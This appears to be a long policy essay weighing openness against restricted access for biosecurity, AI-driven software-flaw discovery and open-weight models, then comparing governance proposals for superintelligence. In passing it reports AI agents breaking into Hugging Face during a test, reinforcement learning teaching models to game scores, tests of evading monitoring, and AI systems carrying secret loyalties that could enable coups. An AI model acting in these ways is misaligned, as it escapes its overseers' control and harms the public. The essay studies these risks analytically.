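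Openness has a much clearer record against natural disease. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within about two days. Unlike a human attacker, a natural virus could not use the published sequence to adapt. But Western countries did not approve the first vaccines until about eleven months later, and someone using a disease as a weapon would not have to wait for regulators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American regulatory meeting took place almost a month after the trial results for one vaccine.

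In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists thought such organisms were probably at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create them. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror life and stopped. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how far to restrict the research, since mirror-image molecules could be useful in medicines. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

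This is a good example of an open warning, because the people who needed to hear it were the few researchers able to move the work forward. The mirror-life scientists could explain the danger because making the organism would still take a great deal of difficult work, whereas Bostrom's imaginary Szilard could not explain it without telling people how to make the weapon. The same publicity would be much riskier if a small team could make the organism in a month.

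Companies that make DNA to order can also screen requests before shipping. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI-altered designs could get past the screening programs. They warned the companies before publishing, software makers improved the programs, and an independent organisation now controls access to the sensitive details. Screeners therefore got the knowledge first, which nobody had managed to arrange for health officials in the bird flu dispute. Screening still depends on how many companies do it, because a customer refused by one can try another.

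The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence, but there are good reasons to expect both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for something harmful that another person made with a weaker model, in which case better technology would give defenders little protection.

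In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders are far from covering every route of attack, because vaccines protect against one disease at a time. Air filters and good masks come closer, because they work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. This is a strong reason to build the defences that Buterin's d/acc programme favours, but few buildings have such filters yet.

### More flaws, and about the same share exploited

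AI sharply improved people's ability to find software flaws in 2026, which makes computer security a much better test of whether defence keeps up. By mid-November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

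That percentage offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws can grow even when the share doesn't. At 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws, but 1,400 of 100,000. VulnCheck had in fact added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones. However, part of the growth in recorded flaws comes from organisations adding old records to the databases, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains.

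Other counts differ. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026), a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by July (Business Standard, *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database*, 2026). None of these counts suggests that attacks have grown faster than discovery, which is encouraging for defenders.

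Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 software flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as for flaws in general. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, so far, the best AI models were more likely to help software makers than attackers. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Its own staff had reported 401 of the 433.

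Publishing a fix protects customers who update immediately but endangers those who wait, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to look for new flaws. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups had joined in within a week.

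The balance can therefore differ between two organisations at the same time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that the largest technology firms are willing to pay for the most advanced defences. Their customers benefit, but many also run specialised software that they must protect themselves. A hospital with one technician and an old booking system may be worse off because of the same AI progress that makes Chrome safer.

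Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA estiment que les cyberdéfenses actuelles ne tiendront bientôt* that OpenAI, Anthropic and 126 other organisations signed an open letter in August warning that current defences would not withstand AI-driven attacks for much longer. Some of the signatories sell AI models and security products, so they have a commercial interest in the response. The exploitation figures don't yet support the warning, but they cover past attacks, mostly made with weaker models than the newest ones.

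### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Ed Skoudis, who runs a security-testing company, told IT Brew he hoped defenders could "drain the swamp" before attackers had a comparable model (*Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly*, 2026).

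The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) published its running totals for that search on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws its models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
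| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports another 4,866 flaws that had reached maintainers but had no recorded fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck's count differs from Anthropic's total because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

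Even the larger number is only 12 per cent of the flaws reported. Many of the reports were recent, which explains some of the gap. But the ledger already listed about 2,300 reported flaws in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes had been for those older reports, maintainers would have fixed just over a quarter of them.

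The main shortage is of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers also have to deal with false alarms. Those of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using another Anthropic tool to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

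This matters a great deal for Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, because their model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. If they fix only a fraction f, the attacker is left with

A × (1 − f × D/N)

When both sides search equally hard, better searching eventually helps the defender only if f is more than one half. If f were 12 per cent and both sides found all 100 flaws, the attacker would still have 88 to use. The 12 per cent figure comes from one open-source programme at one moment, so it does not describe software in general. But wherever repair stays this slow, giving everybody better search tools could favour attackers indefinitely.

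*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of how defenders should divide their money, supports the same conclusion. When attacks were very cheap, the model's best plan put all the extra money into responding faster rather than finding more flaws. Compared with spending only on finding flaws, this plan reduced the expected time an attacker spent inside the system by 62 per cent and the defender's total cost by 38 per cent.

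Duplicate reports also affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's ledger lists 1,654 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates, and Garrity argues that the longer a report waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. The duplicates make Anthropic's record less impressive, but in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model such overlap helps defenders, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw an attacker would have found. It also makes leaving a known flaw unfixed more dangerous.

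Restricted access has created problems of trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for results it won't release in detail. Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, which lets people check later that it has not altered the record, but they cannot see the finding until then. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew that a collection of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for spies and criminals.

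In December, Anthropic and OpenAI held back potentially more serious findings. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

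Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for bird flu, because organisations can switch to the newer standards without knowing how the attack works. The secrecy may not last long, though, because if two companies made such discoveries separately, a third could too. Outsiders also have to rely on official assurances, although Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Any intelligence agency that knew the method could use it against foreign communications until everyone had switched.

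### Open-weight models

Limiting access to an AI model protects people only until somebody else releases a comparable one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, as Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

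Project Glasswing had been running for almost seven months when Anthropic published its November totals. A head start that long is much more useful to a company that can fix its own program in two weeks than to volunteers who have fixed about one in eight reported flaws.

Developers of open models can try to leave out dangerous skills. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from being good at programming, which no developer wants to remove. Anybody with the weights could also retrain the model to restore the missing skills. Still, critics of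 open models might not have expected this much restraint from a company in a competitive market.

The Republican chairs of two House committees raised a different objection in November. They called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. Switching to American models might reduce dependence on China, but it would not stop criminals from downloading them.

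In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recommend judging the danger of misuse by "marginal risk", which depends on how much an open model adds to what people could already do with existing tools and how well existing defences would cope. An open model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if closed models can write them too, but the added risk would be large if a model let beginners do what only a few experts can do now.

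### Resilience or restricted access

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case against restricting AI models. They want governments to improve resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands would become harder to enforce as the cost of building it fell. The policy would also concentrate power and create single points of failure, since one leak could defeat it. They add that a request to a model often doesn't reveal its purpose. An honest company and a fraudster may ask for the same email, so most protection has to come from outside the model, for example from email filters and browser warnings.

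The evidence from computer security supports much of this. Open models catch up within months, and people can repair most damage from a cyberattack, though repairs can be expensive. But resilience takes time and money. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos, and that releasing one without them would make attacks much cheaper for almost anyone. Withholding the model gave at least some defenders time to prepare. Restricted access lasted only about two months, because in June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

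Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for engineered diseases because, like Popper's method of learning from mistakes, it works best when people can undo the harm. Even a one-year delay in the spread of dangerous knowledge would be worthwhile if governments used the time to install air filters and stockpile masks. If they did nothing, the delay would only postpone the danger.

The two sides could agree more easily on screening DNA orders. Screening restricts access to dangerous materials, but it is also a defence outside the model, so it works whether a customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments should keep such safeguards because a country that dropped its safety rules to get ahead would lose its lead long before it recovered the lost safety. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems,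 he notes, shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months.

### Where openness helps, and how to find out

The evidence supports different policies in different fields:

| Field | What to share widely | What to hold back, at least for a while | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disease | Genetic sequences and outbreak reports | Very little beyond patients' private details | Time from the first cases to widespread protection |
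| Engineered disease | General warnings and designs for broad defences | Methods that would make an attack easier | How far an outbreak would spread before defences worked |
| Software | Fixes, and tools that help maintainers repair code | Details of flaws that nobody has fixed | Share of users protected before the first attack |
| Cryptography | Which standards to adopt, and how soon | New methods of attack | Share of important systems that have switched |
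| Open-weight models | Models that add little to an attacker's abilities | Models that add a great deal | What people can do with the model and without it |

No available source gives the most useful figure for software, which is the share of computers that already have the fix on the day attackers first exploit a flaw. Anthropic counts the fixes that maintainers have released, but warns that users may not have installed them. VulnCheck counts the flaws that attackers exploit, but not the customers who were still exposed when the attacks began. Researchers could combine the two approaches by following a sample of flaws and recording this share for each. If the share rose as AI models improved, that would support wider access to the models. If it fell, better search tools would be finding flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and defenders would need more maintainers and faster updates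 before they needed more discoveries.

Developers can measure a model's marginal risk by giving some volunteers the model and others only existing tools, then comparing how well they do on harmless tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones. They have to do this before publishing the weights, because they can't recall them afterwards. A trial with 100 volunteers would probably miss a model that helps only one person in 10,000 to do something catastrophic, so a reassuring result should be treated as stronger evidence about scam emails than about pandemics. Governments can test biological defences with drills, such as timing how quickly they can detect a simulated outbreak and get masks to hospitals. Waiting for better evidence from real attacks is reasonable for most software, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before governments had that evidence.

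## How proposals for governing advanced AI divide power

Governments and companies also have to decide how to handle advanced AI before they know how dangerous it will be. The main worry is superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Many researchers expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might have more power than any government has ever had, and if nobody controlled it, the result could be an existential catastrophe. Any plan therefore has to specify who may build such systems, who checks the builders and who can stop them.

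### A race for one country to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI might automate AI research within a few years, and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. He expected the US government to run this work as what he called "the Project", with the leading researchers working in secure facilities under a government chain of command. He argued that a comfortable lead over China would give the Project time to make its systems safe.

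Under Aschenbrenner's proposal for the Project, the president and security officials would make the decisions and watch the researchers closely to keep secrets from spies. An American company could hardly refuse to take part, and other countries would have little bargaining power once the United States was ahead. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitution to restrain the Project. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and hopes "the wisdom of the Framers" will let different values flourish.

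Deogin (Gideon Futerman) used Sears's theory of macrosecuritisation failure to argue that Aschenbrenner's essay would help cause the race it describes. The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, but this is weaker evidence than Deogin's other arguments. American scientists kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's project had failed, so a government can keep racing without a competitor. Officials who had justified the Project by national survival would also find it hard to use their lead to work on safety. And if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China would have a strong reason to attack before the Project finished.

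Stephen Clare commented on Deogin's post that incentives matter more than narratives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a safety treaty would be unstable, because a country that broke it might gain a permanent advantage within months. This is a serious problem for any treaty with weak inspection. But the chance of a permanent advantage also makes the race unstable, because it gives the losing side a strong reason to stop the winner by force. Deogin adds that agreement may be easier than it was over the Baruch plan in 1946, when the Americans already had the bomb, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up.

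### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy based on the threat of force. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran a company that supplied data for training AI. They expect a state to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The state might start by spying, then covertly disrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and think it already describes the position of the great powers, because data centres are large and fragile. The paper recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

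Some security-centred proposals combine deterrence with restricted access. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies would guard their models' weights against theft, and developers would screen customers before letting them use dangerous capabilities. This arrangement resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a few powerful states restraining one another and jointly keeping the most dangerous capabilities from everyone else. States that can retaliate would have some power to refuse restrictions, but a small country would have very little, even if it had a large data centre.

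Deterrence requires no trust, and it restrains the most powerful states, which is what Cremer and Kemp wanted. But radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a breakthrough in software may look like an ordinary week at a data centre. Suppose each of two states has a 3 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed. The chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is

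1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 per cent

Most false alarms would probably lead to spying or minor sabotage, but one during a war over Taiwan might lead to much worse. Deterrence also has no natural end, since each state has to keep watching for as long as the other could resume.

### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence until it could be done safely. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor every computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. They would also outlaw research that made superintelligence easier to build or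 the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using many existing AI systems.

The limits on chips and calculations work together. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. A hidden cluster of 16 would reach the limit only after

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. However, the limit would weaken as people found more efficient methods. If the calculations needed for a given ability halved every year, a run at the limit in seven years' time could match one more than a hundred times larger today.

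MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, and advocates of open knowledge will find the research restrictions hardest to accept. Inspectors can count chips, but to police ideas they would have to question scientists and look at unpublished work. The United States and China would largely decide what counted as dangerous and when to lift the proposed halt. If both had to agree to lift it, either could keep it in force indefinitely. Other countries could refuse to join the coalition, but refusing would offer limited protection because members could still act against projects they considered dangerous.

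MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An American law would not bind China. Unlike MIRI's halt, a permanent ban also makes no provision for allowing such systems once people know how to build them safely, although a later Congress could repeal it.

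Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, fear that dramatic accounts of AI narrow the policies governments consider. They compared a statement by MIRI, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate, and a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which emphasises present harms such as surveillance. They associate warnings of extinction with centralised control by experts. One text from each camp is weak evidence, but their concern fits MIRI's proposed agreement, in which two governments and their technical advisers would make decisions that affect everyone.

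### Slowing the leading companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter left open the harder question of who should use those tools to slow development.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps to pace AI development. He wanted outside evaluators inside each leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,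 during a test that July. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Later that month the White House chose a looser arrangement. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

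Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing that Congress require five things of companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments** before they train a powerful model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- **Testing** by the government or licensed auditors, with a regulator able to block a model that is too dangerous.
- **Embedded evaluators** with the same sort of access as employees, like the supervisors who work inside banks.
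- **A speed limit on self-improvement**, beginning with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.
- **Capability thresholds** that companies could cross only with suitable safeguards, or else a limit on the computing power they spend on making AI more capable.

The wait would matter more as AI research became faster. If each much stronger model could not be used to build the next for 90 days, AI-led research could produce at most about four such generations a year, however fast it ran. With a 60-day wait, the maximum would be six. The regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would get limited exemptions.

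Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, although smaller-scale research has continued.

Amodei's plan is much less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags because inspectors would watch a few companies, not ordinary users. The plan would bind every covered American company but no Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could erase American companies' whole three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, though they would lose less of it if people still did much of the research. Amodei therefore wants to slow China as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills tightening controls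 on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block China's remote access to data centres. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Enforcement is another weakness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that anyone has explained how to stop companies from gaming them. The blogger also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them could miss as much as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq did.

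### Deciding how intelligent is too intelligent

A few hours after Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match people's, if it were far beyond their understanding. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, beginning with the ability to monitor what a model is doing.

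They suggest perplexity as the main yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability p, then

loss = −(average of ln p)

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the loss of the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right fragment of text rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 45. These small changes in loss accompanied very large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

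Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his own company's figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool but finds drawbacks in using it as a limit. It measures a model after its initial training on text, before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and act on instructions. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison he made between OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

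| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects companies to game such a limit and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to maximise their scores instead of doing what people want. He prefers to combine tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, with embedded auditors and a delay before internal use. These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed using other evaluations too.

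OpenAI has been less clear about who would enforce the limits. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not specify the first safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not describe how, and the companies will make that decision until somebody does.

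### Selling shares to the world

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes giving people outside the leading country a financial stake in advanced AI. Companies would develop it under their host government's laws, and investors anywhere could buy shares. Bostrom thinks this would be fairer than a secret national project and easier to arrange than a new international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, because company law and stock markets already exist. A country whose citizens owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it.

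Directors and large shareholders would make most decisions, subject to the host government, which could tighten the rules or seize the company. People who chose not to invest would still be exposed to the risk. The proposal departs sharply from the emphasis on world governance in Bostrom's earlier work, and it does little to address a race between companies.

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November suggests how widely such a plan might spread ownership. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so it raised about 5 per cent of its value. A 1 per cent stake would have cost about $15 billion, more than many poor countries produce in a year. Dividing the whole company equally among everybody alive would have given each person shares worth about $190. Public share sales are therefore a modest form of openness, unless governments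 or foundations buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

### Whether safety rules protect the companies that ask for them

Critics of Amodei's plan accuse him of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the charge in a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", and questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator they favoured.

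Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that safety rules could hurt smaller competitors because audits are largely a fixed cost, which large companies can absorb more easily. An audit costing $20 million a year, for example, would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and all the revenue of one earning $20 million. It argues for product liability instead, because damages grow with the harm a company causes. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy.

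KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. He says he sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings to take the job and that government ethics officials approved his position. Jensen Huang, who opposes a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips for new data centres. Nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain or lose money, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

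Amodei's November plan partly addresses this charge. The new rules would apply only at or near the frontier, states could go further than federal law, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He thinks liability cannot replace regulation. For the worst disasters this must be right, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Even if a disaster killed a billion people and left survivors, a responsible company worth $1.5 trillion could pay at most $1,500 for each victim by selling everything it owned.

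He leaves the most important detail, where the frontier begins, to a regulator. A high threshold would protect start-ups, while a low one could impose expensive rules on many of them and on the developers of open-weight models. Critics also have some evidence about Anthropic's lobbying. The company's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that federal law should override state law only narrowly. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that a draft bill the company was promoting came to light in October, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's provisions on state laws.

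The economist Alex Tabarrok (not Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote about Bostrom's urn) doubts that this is typical regulatory capture, according to UA.News. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes more politically important. This is a good reason to decide the thresholds in public, where rivals can object. His argument is less reassuring about the years after Congress passes a law, when the public has lost interest but the companies' lawyers are still following the issue.

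On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Critics call it a cartel if the companies agree privately and regulatory capture if they ask for legislation. Sacks proposes instead that each company slow down on its own. But OpenAI says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused work on its most capable models in September, without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards. A law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage and reduce their need for private agreements.

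### How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations are deciding how much danger the public should accept. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks while elected representatives and regulators decide which ones are tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies use the supposed arms race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify putting unreliable systems into weapons and critical infrastructure.

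Their complaint about who decides applies to every proposal in which a company sets its own limit. But Starr's standards also support taking extinction seriously. He suggested that nuclear power should impose at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. If building superintelligence carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times Starr's upper bound. A regulator applying that bound could not dismiss a 1 per cent risk as small, but would still need a way to judge whether the estimate was sound.

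People in poorer countries have even less influence over these decisions. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises rules that measure danger by computing power. In January 2025 the US government sorted countries into tiers, giving close allies unrestricted access to advanced chips and setting quotas for many others. It announced the end of that system within four months, and in December it approved sales of powerful chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie conclude that "security" came to mean whatever suited American industry and diplomacy because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent.

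Critics argue that limits on computing power amount to enforced underdevelopment for poorer countries, because local companies have to rent AI from abroad. Citizens of these countries also face imported surveillance systems that need far less computing power than a chatbot. Small specialised models can be useful weapons too, as Ukraine's army has shown by running them on modest hardware. Kaplan's figures unexpectedly support this argument. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A rule based on that threshold would therefore have missed those models.

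Defenders of the restrictions can reply that poor countries would suffer too if somebody misused a powerful model. MIRI's agreement would leave many current systems available to everyone, and Amodei's domestic rules would apply only to the most advanced American developers. These are fair replies about access, but they don't address poor countries' lack of a say in how much danger is acceptable. Gupta and Reddie want governments to test what systems can do and update the rules to match, which would at least tie restrictions to a harm that outsiders could dispute.

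### Using AI to seize power

Most of these plans try to keep dangerous AI away from rivals, criminals or careless companies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the people who legitimately control such AI. It treats a small group's seizure of power as a catastrophic risk in its own right and identifies three ways AI could make such a seizure easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others later use throughout a government. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

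Loyal machines would make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If obedient machines replaced 15 of them, the chance would rise to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, so the figures are only an illustration, but constitutions do depend on many people being willing to disobey an illegal order. Aschenbrenner's faith in the American founders is much less reassuring if the Project's machines obey whoever heads the chain of command.

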